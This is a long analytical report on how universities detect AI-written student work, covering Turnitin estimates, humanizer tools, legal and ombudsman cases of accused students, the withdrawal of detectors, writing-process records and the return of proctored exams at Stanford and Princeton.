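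These counts include work from courses that allow AI, so they can overstate cheating. They also leave out disguised text. A humanizer can lower the headline figure without evading detection completely, since an essay whose score drops from 95% to 60% no longer counts toward the 19.4%.

Turnitin counts 19.4% of American submissions as written largely by AI, but the true share depends partly on how many AI-written essays have been through a humanizer. If the detector still catches about 84% of AI-written documents, as in its 2023 tests, and nobody uses a humanizer, the true share would be about 23%. If a quarter of AI-written essays have been humanized and the detector catches one in ten of those, it would be about 30%. If half have been humanized, it would be about 41%. These estimates are rough because nobody knows what proportion is humanized, and Turnitin's August 2025 update may catch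 far more than one in ten, which would lower the last two figures.

The comparison between countries has the same problem. If British and Australian students disguised their AI text more often than American students, they would look more honest in Turnitin's data. There is no evidence that they do, but the data can't rule it out. Changes over time are just as ambiguous, because a falling count could mean less AI writing or better humanizers.

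The results also depend on whose documents the software checks. Quetext ran 500,000 documents through its detector in 2026, and about 450,000 scored 80% or higher. This does not show that AI writes nine documents in ten, because people probably tend to check text that they already suspect or know a chatbot wrote. Turnitin's figures are better in this respect, because universities often submit the work of whole classes.

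A supervised exam is another check. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* describes an in-person test that Serrano, a professor at Brown University, gave one class after a term in which students could have used AI on their work. According to the article, half of the apparent knowledge disappeared without AI. Humanizers can't affect this evidence because students have to answer for themselves. But the test covered only one class, and in-person exams would probably lower even honest students' marks, since they lose their notes and have less time.

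### Is cheating a tenth of student AI use?

Jenny Maxwell, Grammarly's head of education, told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the Oman Observer, that cheating has always existed and makes up only about 10% of student AI use. Her company sells a humanizer and benefits if the figure is low. Whether the figure is right depends on what it is a percentage of.

Maxwell's estimate of 10% is plausible as a share of uses. In the HEPI survey, the nine kinds of use add up to 292 answers for every 100 students. Putting AI text directly into assessed work accounts for 12 of them, or 4%. Adding text that students generated and then edited brings the total to 54, or 18%. The estimate falls between these two shares, but this is a crude test, because a student who asks for an explanation every day counts the same as one who asked once, and some of the generated text was allowed.

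Maxwell's figure looks too low as a share of students. Chirikov's is similar, at 9% of AI users, but it is a minimum from 2024, and his rate for daily users was 26%. Daily use has probably become more common since then. In American polls, about one student in five admitted to having AI write a full assignment, which also suggests a higher share, although some of those students may have had permission.

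Turnitin's figure of 19.4% of submitted essays is already about twice Maxwell's figure for American institutions, before any correction for disguised text. In the UK and Australia the count is close to 10%. Some of that work broke no rule, and without knowing how much, nobody can convert Turnitin's count into a cheating rate.

A small share of a student's AI use can also cover most of the work a university marks. Axios reports that nearly a third of 483 students surveyed at the Kogod business school use AI 11 or more times a week, which is at least 132 times over a 12-week term. If a student had a chatbot write 13 assignments against the rules and used it for revision the other 119 times, cheating would be about 10% of her AI use, but she might not have written any of her marked work herself.

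## Case reports of accused students

Court rulings and the decisions of complaints bodies are the best sources on what happens to a student after an instructor decides that a chatbot wrote her essay. Unlike surveys, they record the evidence, the university's procedure and the reasons for the outcome. They rarely settle who wrote the work, since judges mostly ask whether the university treated the student fairly.

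### A 100% score at Adelphi

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. Newby has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with the essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and reported him for misconduct, citing a Turnitin score of 100% AI-written. According to Newsday, Adelphi also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student.

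Oelze suspected that Newby had used Grammarly, which corrects grammar but can also generate text. He wrote that Newby admitted using Grammarly but denied that AI had written the essay. Newby's parents ran the essay through Grammarly's own AI detector and ZeroGPT's, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

Michael Lacombe, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, found Newby responsible on 3 December and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to investigate and reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to hold students responsible unless they contested the claim a second time. He encouraged Newby to contest it. Newby asked for an appeal on 5 December, and Lacombe refused it two days later. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that Newby's parents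 hired a lawyer when they learned that a second offence could mean expulsion.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline asks only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules, and Marber found that Adelphi had done both. Oelze's email undermined his own accusation, so the finding had no valid basis. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the two detector results in his favour, and let Lacombe rule on an appeal against his own decision.

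CBS News reported that the court had found that Newby did not use AI, but Marber made no such finding and didn't need to. If one detector scores an essay at 100% and another scores it at 0%, they can't both be right, and a university that looks at only one of them has in effect chosen its answer. Nobody suggested that Newby had used a humanizer. But if universities have to weigh the low scores that accused students bring, students who have used humanizers will bring low scores too.

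### An expulsion at Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour exam in August 2024. He could use class materials, but the instructions banned AI. The four faculty members who graded the exam suspected that he had used it anyway. *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW, describes their evidence. Yang's answers didn't sound like his earlier writing and contained ideas that the class hadn't covered. When the graders put the questions to ChatGPT, its answers had examples and phrasing nearly identical to his, including several exact matches.

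Yang denied the accusation in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing before a panel of faculty and students. An advocate represented him, and both sides questioned witnesses. When the advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the comparison, the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel "does not create new evidence". The panel unanimously found against Yang, and the university expelled him. As a foreign student, he also lost his legal right to stay in the United States.

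Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. The panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although Yang complained that the university had introduced an AI-probability score.

Both courts that have ruled on the expulsion sided with the university. Yang sued in federal court, arguing that the university had violated his right to due process, which at a public university includes notice of the charges and a fair chance to answer them. The court found that he had received both and dismissed the suit in October 2025, but left him free to sue again. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that the university had followed its own procedures and that substantial evidence supported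 the panel's finding. Neither court re-examined the answers to decide for itself whether Yang had cheated.

The panel probably trusted the graders' sense of what sounds like AI too much. When Isley and colleagues tested admissions officers, those who leaned towards judging a text AI-written were right only 68% of the time. Exact matches with a chatbot's answer are much stronger evidence, because a student's style can't easily explain them. But ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so the strength of a match depends partly on how many answers the graders generated before they found it. The chair stopped a demonstration that might have helped clarify this.

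### When the chatbot's answer is the evidence

Professors at Yale also compared a student's work with ChatGPT's. Thierry Rignol, a French executive-MBA student, sat a four-hour exam in spring 2024 that barred internet access. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) retells the case from a report by Ars Technica. Of the 72 exams, a teaching assistant flagged only Rignol's as suspicious, partly because it was unusually long. One of the professors then ran it through GPTZero, which rated several answers as probably AI-written. The teaching team also found "substantial overlap" between one answer and ChatGPT's, and noted that Rignol did relatively poorly on the question where AI was least helpful. They doubted that anyone could write so much polished prose in four hours, but they didn't test this.

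Some of this is weak evidence. Plenty of honest students do badly on one question, and Rignol argued that detectors mistake the formal prose of non-native speakers for a machine's. The overlap with ChatGPT's answers matters more, but comparing the other 71 exams with those answers would be a useful check. Students who took the same course and answered the same question will overlap with a chatbot to some degree, and the professors need to know how much is normal.

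Rignol's suspension, however, came from a dispute over a file. In August, Yale repeatedly asked him for the Microsoft Word document behind the PDF he had submitted. At his hearing in November, he explained that he had written the exam in Apple Pages, so there was no Word document, and he sent the Pages file an hour later. The committee also wanted to examine his laptop, and he asked whether it could do so the following week. That evening it found him liable for "not being forthcoming", which Yale treats as a separate violation, and he received a one-year suspension. Later that month, it decided that he had also broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

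Rignol sued in February 2025. He lost his bid to sue anonymously, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*, and a judge refused to reinstate him while the case continued. Law360's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge refused because reinstatement would neither clear his name nor undo the harm to his reputation. The ruling did not address the quality of Yale's evidence. By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and was still far from trial.

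A student suing the University of Michigan as Jane Doe says that her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder contribute to a writing style that her instructor took for AI (see Government Technology's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*). According to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), her complaint alleges that the instructor gave a chatbot Doe's outline and treated the resemblance between its text and hers as proof. If so, the comparison was close to worthless as evidence, because a chatbot working from a student's outline will make her points in her order, whoever wrote the essay. The graders at Minnesota, by contrast, had given ChatGPT only the exam questions. A judge refused Doe a preliminary injunction in May 2026, and her case is pending.

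GradPilot's lawsuit tracker, which is also marketing for the essay help and AI checker it sells to students, lists six American cases, two of them from secondary schools. In one of the school cases, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to raise the grade of a pupil disciplined for using AI on a history project, because the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke its policy. Newby's lawsuit is the only one on the list that a student clearly won, and no court has yet ruled that a detector is itself unlawful.

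### Complaints to an ombudsman

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA can't decide what mark an essay deserves, but it can judge whether the university reached its decision fairly and recommend that the university reconsider. The OIA's *Casework note* states its basic principle that the university has to prove misconduct. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises anonymised cases, five of which concern students accused of using AI.

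One of the five students had autism, and the university alleged that large parts of their essay were AI-generated. The student supplied details of their planning and notes, and pointed out that the same software had flagged an earlier essay that the university had accepted as their own work. A panel compared the new essay with the student's other work, found misconduct and gave the essay zero. The OIA upheld the student's complaint because the panel hadn't properly considered the planning or shown the student all the work it used for comparison. The university reconsidered and found no misconduct. This is the only one of the five summaries that ends with a university clearing the student.

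Another university relied on an oral exam after Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework. It decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough to have written it. The student said that they had submitted the work long before the exam, and that they had used Grammarly because they believed it was allowed. The OIA upheld the complaint partly because the examiners had tested the student's knowledge of the subject without asking how they had done the assignment. An oral exam held months after an essay is submitted tests memory as well as authorship, so a poor performance is weaker evidence than it would be in the week of submission.

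In another case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the full transcript and found that the student had said only that they used Google to look up synonyms. It told the university to reconsider the AI allegation but did not overturn a separate finding of collusion, because a tutor had given the student more help than the proofreading rules allowed.

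### What gave students away

Few of the documented cases involve deliberate disguise, and none described here centers on a commercial humanizer. The closest is an earlier incident involving Yang. TechSpot reports that, a year before the exam, he submitted homework that still contained an instruction to rewrite the text and "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". Yang said that he had used AI only to check his English, and he received a warning but no further punishment. His explanation is possible, but changing the voice of a text goes beyond checking its English. He gave himself away by carelessly copying the instruction, and deleting that line would have removed the evidence.

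When asked about their dissertation in an oral exam, a student admitted using AI to help write it. The student had not declared this on the submission form and had been through a misconduct process before, and the university gave them zero. They complained to the OIA that they had received no credit for honesty. The OIA found the university's decision reasonable, and it was, because the rules were clear and the student had ignored them. Still, students who hear about this case and the four others may conclude that it is safer to deny everything.

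Fake references can also lead to an accusation. One university accused a postgraduate of using AI after Turnitin flagged an essay that contained them. The student said they had muddled the details of many sources, and produced the correct ones along with earlier versions of the essay. The university failed the student anyway. When the OIA questioned whether it had properly considered this evidence, the university admitted its decision lacked detail and offered to reconsider. Fake references are a good reason to open an investigation, but drafts that show how the argument developed are serious evidence in the student's favour.

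Some confirmed breaches resemble humanizing. At Australian Catholic University, about half of the breaches confirmed in 2024 involved forbidden or undisclosed AI use, and the university told reporters that these included using AI tools to paraphrase or translate (RNZ, 2025). That category would cover both a student who put a chatbot's essay through a humanizer and one who translated her own draft into English.

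### How honest students protect themselves

Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, received a zero on a mock cover letter worth 15% of her final grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025), which describes her case, reports that some students now make hours-long screen recordings of themselves doing their homework. The recordings are laborious to make, but they are relevant evidence because they show how the student wrote the work.

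William Quarterman defended himself at the University of California, Davis, in 2023 after GPTZero flagged his work. GradPilot reports that he cleared his name with the edit history of his Google document. He also showed that GPTZero flagged the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. This common test is weaker evidence than it seems, and much weaker than the edit history, because those texts appear many times in language models' training data and are highly predictable to the models, unlike a new student essay.

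Other students change their writing, like the one who gave up semicolons and those who pay to have their drafts scanned. Universities can encourage this too. The University of Adelaide's *Student case studies around AI* describes "Frank", an international student whose essay on academic integrity received an AI score of 36%. On his course, students who score between 21 and 40% can resubmit. This is kinder than a misconduct charge, but a student who wrote the essay himself has nothing to correct except his style, and he will probably learn to write whatever scores lower. In Atamhenwan's test, Turnitin also tended to overstate the AI share in roughly this range.

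Students who write formally have the most reason to change how they write. Newby and Doe both attribute the style that got them into trouble to disability, and the autistic student who complained to the OIA had been flagged once before. A detector with a low average rate of false flags can still repeatedly flag a few students because of their usual style. Being cleared over one essay does little to protect these students when they submit the next, so a humanizer may look like the only lasting fix.

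Humanizing one's own essay to avoid a flag is a bad fix, because it can ruin the defence that worked for Quarterman. A student who writes an essay over two weeks has a version history that supports her claim to have written it. If she then pastes in a humanized version, the history ends with a block of text she didn't type, and her drafts no longer match what she submitted. She may lower her chance of a flag, but she has much less evidence to show if her instructor becomes suspicious.

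Students have also used detectors on their teachers' writing. An MBA student complained to the OIA that a detector showed the feedback on their dissertation to be partly AI-generated. The university replied that its markers had used a standard template, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint. Formulaic feedback is as likely as a formulaic essay to be mistaken for AI text. At the University at Buffalo, students campaigned against Turnitin's detector after it wrongly flagged a graduate student in 2025, and more than 1,100 people signed a petition asking the university to disable it.

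### Who ends up in the record

Most students in these cases say that a university wronged them and were willing to fight about it. Someone who cheated and accepted a zero has no reason to sue or call a reporter, and an innocent student may accept a light penalty because an appeal would be worse for her than the penalty. The OIA notes that students are probably less likely to complain when the penalty is mild. It still receives few complaints about AI, even though universities tell it that they are handling more AI cases internally.

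Published cases also end in the student's favour more often than unpublished ones. Of the five OIA summaries about accused students, four ended at least partly in the student's favour. But across all complaints about academic discipline that the OIA closed in 2025, including those unrelated to AI, it found 61% not justified. The OIA publishes summaries so that universities can learn from them, and universities can learn more from cases in which one of them made a mistake.

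By contrast, two universities' own records show that only a minority of accusations were dismissed. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases for 2024/25, of which the university found 12 proven. One led to expulsion and three to a mark of zero for the whole year. Australian Catholic University dismissed about a quarter of all its misconduct referrals in 2024 after investigating, and says it dismissed every case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence. These figures aren't error rates, because a panel can wrongly find a case proven, as the universities in the OIA's summaries may have done, or dismiss one for lack of evidence when the student did cheat.

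Case records leave out students who disguised AI text successfully, because nobody accused them. Imperial has more than 20,000 students. If just one in a hundred had handed in forbidden AI text that year, there would have been over 200 such students, but the list has only 14 cases. Departments may have dealt with some minor cases without listing them, but they would have had to do this for a great many students to explain the difference.

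## What universities have done about detection, honour codes and exams

Since 2023, universities have tried to catch more of the students who hand in forbidden AI text and have changed the work they set. Many adopted AI detectors, and a growing number have dropped them. Others ask students to show how they wrote an essay, or have moved marks from essays to supervised exams. Stanford and Princeton, where students had sat exams unsupervised for a century or more, have brought supervisors back. Few universities have measured the results, so most of the evidence concerns what they decided and why.

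### Switching the detectors off

Turnitin is still widely used. Undark (2025) reported that it licenses its software to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students, and that almost three-quarters of California's community colleges use it. The licences include the older plagiarism checker, so these figures don't show how many institutions look at AI scores.

Some universities got an AI detector without really choosing one, because Turnitin at first gave the feature free to every subscriber. It became a paid extra in June 2024. San Francisco State University lost it then because of the new charge, according to *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability* (Alvarado, 2024). The California State University system, which includes San Francisco State, paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, according to Local News Matters (2025). That was about 15% of the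 at least $1.1 million it spent on Turnitin that year.

Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which collects universities' statements, gives Vanderbilt's estimate that the detector could have mislabelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022. By October 2026, Chopra was reporting that American universities were shunning detectors. Government Technology also lists Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin. Such lists tend to mix different decisions, however. Yale disabled Turnitin's AI feature, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a detector. At Boise State University, a committee recommended that neither the university nor individual instructors use one to police students.

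In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026), a vice provost at Washington State University, told instructors in February that the university had ended its contract. He noted that Turnitin had checked 148,547 pieces of work in the autumn of 2024, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. Davis also pointed out that only instructors see the score, so a student can't spot a problem and explain it in advance. He described humanizers as increasingly effective and said detectors had mixed results against them.

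The figure of 1,485 is an estimate that assumes a 1% false-positive rate. It is too high even at that rate, because a false-positive rate applies only to human-written work. If chatbots wrote a fifth of the submissions, there would be just under 1,200 wrong flags at 1%, and about 360 at 0.3%, the highest rate that Isley and colleagues found for GPTZero's AI verdict on admissions essays. That is still a lot of students for one term at one university, although a flag only harms a student if an instructor acts on it.

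The matter reached the WSU Faculty Senate the day after the memo. According to the senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, faculty complained that the university had cancelled the software in the middle of a term without warning. They also objected that it had justified this partly by citing cases that rested on a score alone, which its rules already prohibited. Some instructors had used the score only to decide which essays to compare with a student's earlier writing, and they wanted to know what would replace it. The senate conceded that faculty should have had more notice, but left the question of replacement tools to further discussion.

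The objection about workload is serious. If comparing an essay with a student's earlier work takes 15 minutes, doing so for a class of 120 would take 30 hours. If a detector flags 15% of the essays and the instructor checks only those, it would take four and a half hours. But the instructor then wouldn't check humanized essays that scored low, so the checks would fall mainly on students who didn't disguise anything.

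South African universities are split over whether to use AI detectors. Mashabane (2026) asked nine of them for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*. Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Free State had switched their detectors off or were about to, and the University of the Witwatersrand had never used one. The others use detection scores to some extent, in most cases as supporting information. North-West University defended its detector by citing an accuracy rate of over 98% and a false-positive rate below 1%. Boise State's committee attributes a similar 98% figure to Turnitin. Such accuracy rates can't be relied on for disguised text.

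Many students in South Africa write in a second or third language. In *Why universities are turning off the ‘AI polygraph’* (Davison, 2026), Mario Landman, an academic at a private education group, says that detectors risk penalising students from disadvantaged backgrounds. He relied on the 2023 figure of 61% for essays by non-native speakers, but his concern now applies better to students who use AI to correct their English where the rules allow it.

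In Australia, Curtin University announced in *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that it would turn off Turnitin's AI detection on all campuses from 1 January 2026, in the interests of "trust and clarity". Australian Catholic University had dropped its detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, according to *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* (2025), a summary by the radio station Y94.

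| University | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Disabled its detector, August 2023 | Risk of mislabelling papers |
| San Francisco State | Lost the feature, June 2024 | Extra charge |
| Australian Catholic | Dropped its detector, March 2025 | Ineffective |
| Cape Town | Disabled its detector, October 2025 | Unreliable |
| Stellenbosch | Stopped using it, end of 2025 | Unreliable |
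| Curtin | Disabled it, January 2026 | Trust, and fairer, more secure assessment |
| Washington State | Cancelled its contract, February 2026 | False positives and student complaints |
| Free State | Planned to stop from July 2026 | Too inaccurate for so serious an accusation |

Most of these universities stress the danger to honest students. The best recent tests suggest that this danger is smaller than in 2023 for students who use no AI, at least with the better detectors. The stronger reasons for switching detectors off are that a good humanizer can defeat them almost completely and that permitted editing triggers them. A university could reasonably keep a detector if it allowed no AI and only wanted to catch careless students.

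These universities don't seem to have published figures on whether cheating rose or fell afterwards. Sukaina Walji, who directs Cape Town's centre for learning and teaching, told Mashabane that removing the detector had brought a "productive shift in focus" towards learning. Staff may well feel that way, but their impression doesn't show that students write more of their own essays.

### Rules about what a score can prove

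Most universities that keep a detector tell staff to treat its score as a reason to look further. At the University of Melbourne, staff then talk to the student and can ask for drafts or notes and discuss how she developed the argument. The university's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* tells students that a request to explain their work isn't in itself an accusation. The University at Buffalo and Vaal University of Technology say they never discipline a student on a score alone. According to AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, the Australian regulator TEQSA (the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency) permits detectors but advises against relying on them alone.

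Instructors don't always follow such rules. Davis reported that Washington State's hearing boards found the student not responsible in 33% of the AI cases they heard between 2023 and 2025 because the instructor's only evidence was a detector score. These students still had to go through an accusation and a hearing, which the university could have spared them by rejecting the cases when instructors filed them.

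A rule against relying on the score alone also sets no clear standard for the other evidence. An instructor who has seen a score of 90% will probably find the essay's style more suspicious, and may then count that impression as a second piece of evidence. Fake references and a student's inability to explain his argument are better evidence because neither depends on the score. In July 2026, HEPI published a proposal that universities stop using detection as primary evidence until the tools have been independently validated. It also asked the OIA and the Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews standards in British universities, to issue joint guidance that scores alone can't justify discipline.

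Some universities instead set a fixed threshold. Moorhouse and Jia report this without naming any institution. The University of Adelaide's rule that let "Frank" resubmit is one published example, though a mild one. A threshold treats all students alike and reduces disputes, but it relies on an exact percentage that Turnitin often gets wrong, and it gives students a number to aim for. Moorhouse and Jia report that their students now treat revision mainly as a way to lower their score, when it should be a chance to reconsider their argument.

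British universities may be more cautious about detection. Two readers commented on Moorhouse and Jia's article that universities in the UK, and especially in Scotland, more often than not don't use it. This is thin evidence, but British policies are hard to survey. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) is based on only 96 policies, because 41% of institutions had no public AI policy that fitted its scope. *The perfect storm*, a 2026 report on British universities, describes rules that vary between schools and even between modules on the same degree, so a student could face a strict detection threshold in one module and no detection in the next.

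Using a humanizer usually counts as misconduct only indirectly, because the student has handed in forbidden or undeclared AI text. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* comes closest to a rule about the tools themselves. It warns students that many free detectors report AI in human-written work in order to sell "humaniser" tools, and that the university's own detector often catches the humanized text. It also says that putting work into a free online tool can lead to a misconduct investigation, because the company might reuse the work or sell it to other students. By that reasoning, a student who pastes her own essay into a free detector commits the same breach as one who puts a chatbot's essay through a free humanizer, while a student who pays for a humanizer might not.

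A rule that named humanizers would have to deal with the overlap between these tools and ordinary paraphrasing software. A simpler rule would forbid students to disguise how they produced their work, whatever software they used. It would also cover autotypers, but it would not apply to a student who rewords her own paragraph and says so.

### Asking how the student wrote it

Records of how a student wrote an essay are attractive as evidence because they can clear the student as well as show misconduct. Tools such as Grammarly's Authorship and GPTZero's Replay record more than a document's ordinary version history. Goldbach, whose company sells this sort of technology, proposes that universities assess the drafts along with the essay. He describes a student who has to rebuild an argument that fails in the fourth draft, and says that this process is the learning.

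Goldbach also calls the drafting record "the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake". This is true of paraphrasers, but autotypers are designed to fake it. In his own example, an autotyper types out a finished essay and leaves a history in which the argument never really changes. Instructors might therefore look for changes in the argument, which are harder to fake than hours spent in the document. Sellers could learn to imitate those changes too, and a chatbot can already write notes or a research log on request.

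A typing record also has a limit that better software wouldn't remove. It shows that someone entered the words at a certain speed, not that they thought of them. So it is better at protecting an honest student than at catching a dishonest one. A long, messy history with abandoned paragraphs strongly supports the student's account, but a missing history proves little, because some people draft on paper or, like Thierry Rignol at Yale, in a program the university didn't expect.

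If a university makes writing records compulsory, every student has to write under observation because some of them cheat. The record can show when a student worked, how long they paused and what they deleted. It might also cause problems for disabled students, who are the most likely to use dictation software, since dictated text may arrive in blocks that look like pasting. Voluntary records avoid some of these problems, but once most of a class volunteers, an instructor may suspect the students who don't.

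Davis warned instructors that sending student work to an outside detection company could violate students' intellectual property rights and FERPA, the US law that protects student records. The same caution seems to apply to companies that store keystrokes, since they would hold far more data about each student than a detection company does.

Reading the records of 120 essays, at ten minutes each, would also take an instructor 20 hours on top of marking. Landman suggests grading the process, with research logs, drafts and a reflection in which students justify how they used AI. This makes the extra reading part of the marking, but it gives students more to write, and a chatbot can write reflections too. Instructors would spend less time if they asked all students to keep their drafts and read them only when a student's work raised a doubt. This would keep most of the benefit to students who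 are falsely accused.

### Honour codes

Under an honour code, students pledge not to cheat and often promise to report classmates who do. In return, the university trusts them to sit exams without a supervisor. Princeton introduced its code in 1893 and Haverford College in 1897. Stanford's, written by students in 1921, barred instructors from taking "unusual or unreasonable precautions" against cheating, which included supervising exams. Students usually run the hearings too. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* describes the University of Virginia's broader code, under which students promise not to lie, cheat or steal. Until recently, expulsion was its only penalty. Since 2023, students who admit guilt can take two semesters away or propose their own way of making amends.

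Older American surveys, many by the researcher Donald McCabe, generally found that students at colleges with honour codes admitted to less cheating than students elsewhere. It is unclear how much of the difference the codes caused, because colleges with codes are often small and selective, and students who have signed a pledge may be more reluctant to admit breaking it.

Peer reporting has worked much less well. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), Stanford had 136 honour code violations in 2018–19, of which students reported two, and 393 in 2020–21, of which students reported none. Both years came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't explain the lack of reporting. Brian Conrad, a mathematician who helped to review the code, told the paper that the system had assumed students would "rat each other out" and that this "had been broken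 here for a long time".

The same was true at Princeton. In a 2025 survey by the campus newspaper, 44.6% of seniors said they had known of a violation and chosen not to report it. *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* (Shibu, 2026) reports that about 30% of seniors admit to cheating. In his proposal to end unsupervised exams, Michael Gordin, dean of the college, argued that AI had made cheating easier to do and, because students can now cheat on a small device, harder for classmates to notice. Classmates who did notice were less willing to report it because they feared being shamed or having their personal details published on social media. More of them reported anonymously, which made their reports difficult to follow up.

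Stanford moved first, beginning a trial of supervised exams with seven courses in spring 2024 (The Stanford Daily, *Faculty Senate authorizes exam proctoring, hears questions on White Plaza altercation*). On 23 April 2026, the Faculty Senate voted unanimously to allow supervised exams throughout the university. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports that instructors in the trial found they could assess learning better and that students were less frustrated. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who co-chaired the group that ran the trial, said the old system had put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to either cheat to keep up or report their friends. Stanford's account doesn't give cheating rates with and without supervision, so the trial is better evidence that people liked the change than that it reduced cheating.

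*Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* says that instructors may supervise in-person exams from 1 September 2026 but don't have to. It recommends that departments treat all sections of a course alike.

Princeton went further and made supervision compulsory for all in-class exams from 1 July 2026. The faculty approved this on 11 May with one vote against (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). Supervisors who suspect a student of cheating note what they saw without interrupting and report it to the student-run Honor Committee, which still decides the case. The Princeton professor Kim Lane Scheppele explained in a message that much of the demand for supervision came from students who felt unable to enforce the code themselves (quoted in AACRAO, *Princeton introduces proctoring changing century old honor code*).

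Students were less united than the faculty. In a survey of 806 students that spring, 50.1% favoured supervised exams and 44.9% opposed them. Even if the sample was random, an evenly split student body could produce a gap that small by chance. In comments on Bonette's article, several alumni regretted the change, and one wrote that it implied Princeton expected its students to cheat. Another thought that stress and competition were the real causes of cheating and that better-designed assessments would do more good than supervisors.

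The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (September 2026) reported a rise in AI cases, which may reflect more cheating, more reporting, or both. Supervisors will probably push the number up further at first because they will see cheating that classmates missed or ignored. That increase would not mean the policy had failed.

These reforms don't address humanizers directly, because Princeton's rule covers in-class exams and students use humanizers on essays they write elsewhere. Take-home work still relies on the pledge, with no classmates present to notice violations. The reforms could reduce the use of humanizers if instructors respond by moving marks from essays to exams, as some already are. Kathryn Stoner, a political scientist at Stanford, gave up a take-home midterm and adopted online supervision because she worried that students were misusing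 AI. Conrad regrets that grades will probably have to depend far more on timed tests than they used to.

### Supervised exams and open assignments

The University of Sydney uses a two-lane approach to separate work it can vouch for from work it can't. It supervises students in secure assessments and controls whether they can use AI, but doesn't try to do either in open ones. Davis recommends this approach to instructors at Washington State. According to the Office for Students and Advance HE, the University of Bath has adopted a similar model, in which each assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free setting or assume that students will use AI.

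This design is appealing because it gives students little opportunity or reason to use a humanizer. They can't use one in a supervised exam, and on an open assignment they have no AI use to hide, as long as the marking doesn't depend on their having worked alone. Honest students don't need one for protection either, because a detector flag on an open assignment doesn't imply misconduct.

The design's effect depends on how the marks are divided. If open coursework counts for 60% and a supervised exam for 40%, a student who gets 90% on the coursework by using a chatbot and 10% in the exam finishes with 58%, a comfortable pass in most British universities. If the university also requires her to pass the exam, she fails. Without that requirement, a two-lane design could make things worse, because it openly allows the chatbot-written coursework that lets weak students pass.

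Few of the people who write guidance still defend banning AI in unsupervised work. Curtin University tells its educators that AI use "cannot be reliably detected or prohibited in unsupervised settings". That is a little too strong, because a ban still influences students who want to follow the rules. But if some students obey and others don't, the ban puts the honest ones at a disadvantage in marks. One alumnus who objected to Princeton's new rule suggested much the same split as Sydney's, with some exams that expect students to use the internet and others that involve blue books, pencils and phones left at the door.

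A two-hour exam measures little of what a student learns from working on an essay for six weeks, such as how to find sources, change her mind and organise a long argument. An oral exam on the finished essay measures more of this, because the student still has to do the research and then defend it. Landman lists oral defences and in-class writing among the replacements for take-home essays, and Mondaq's legal guidance, *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, mentions professors who have begun to hold oral exams. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour students who think fast and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. He sells a rival method, but his objection is fair, especially when the oral exam carries all the marks. An oral exam does much less harm as a short check on who wrote the essay, with the marks still going to the writing.

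Regulators have pushed universities in this direction without prescribing a model. In England, the Office for Students requires that "each assessment is valid and reliable". This wording appears in the version of its *Regulatory framework* dated 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An essay that a chatbot can write in minutes is hard to call a valid test of the student who submits it, so many current assignments may not meet this requirement.

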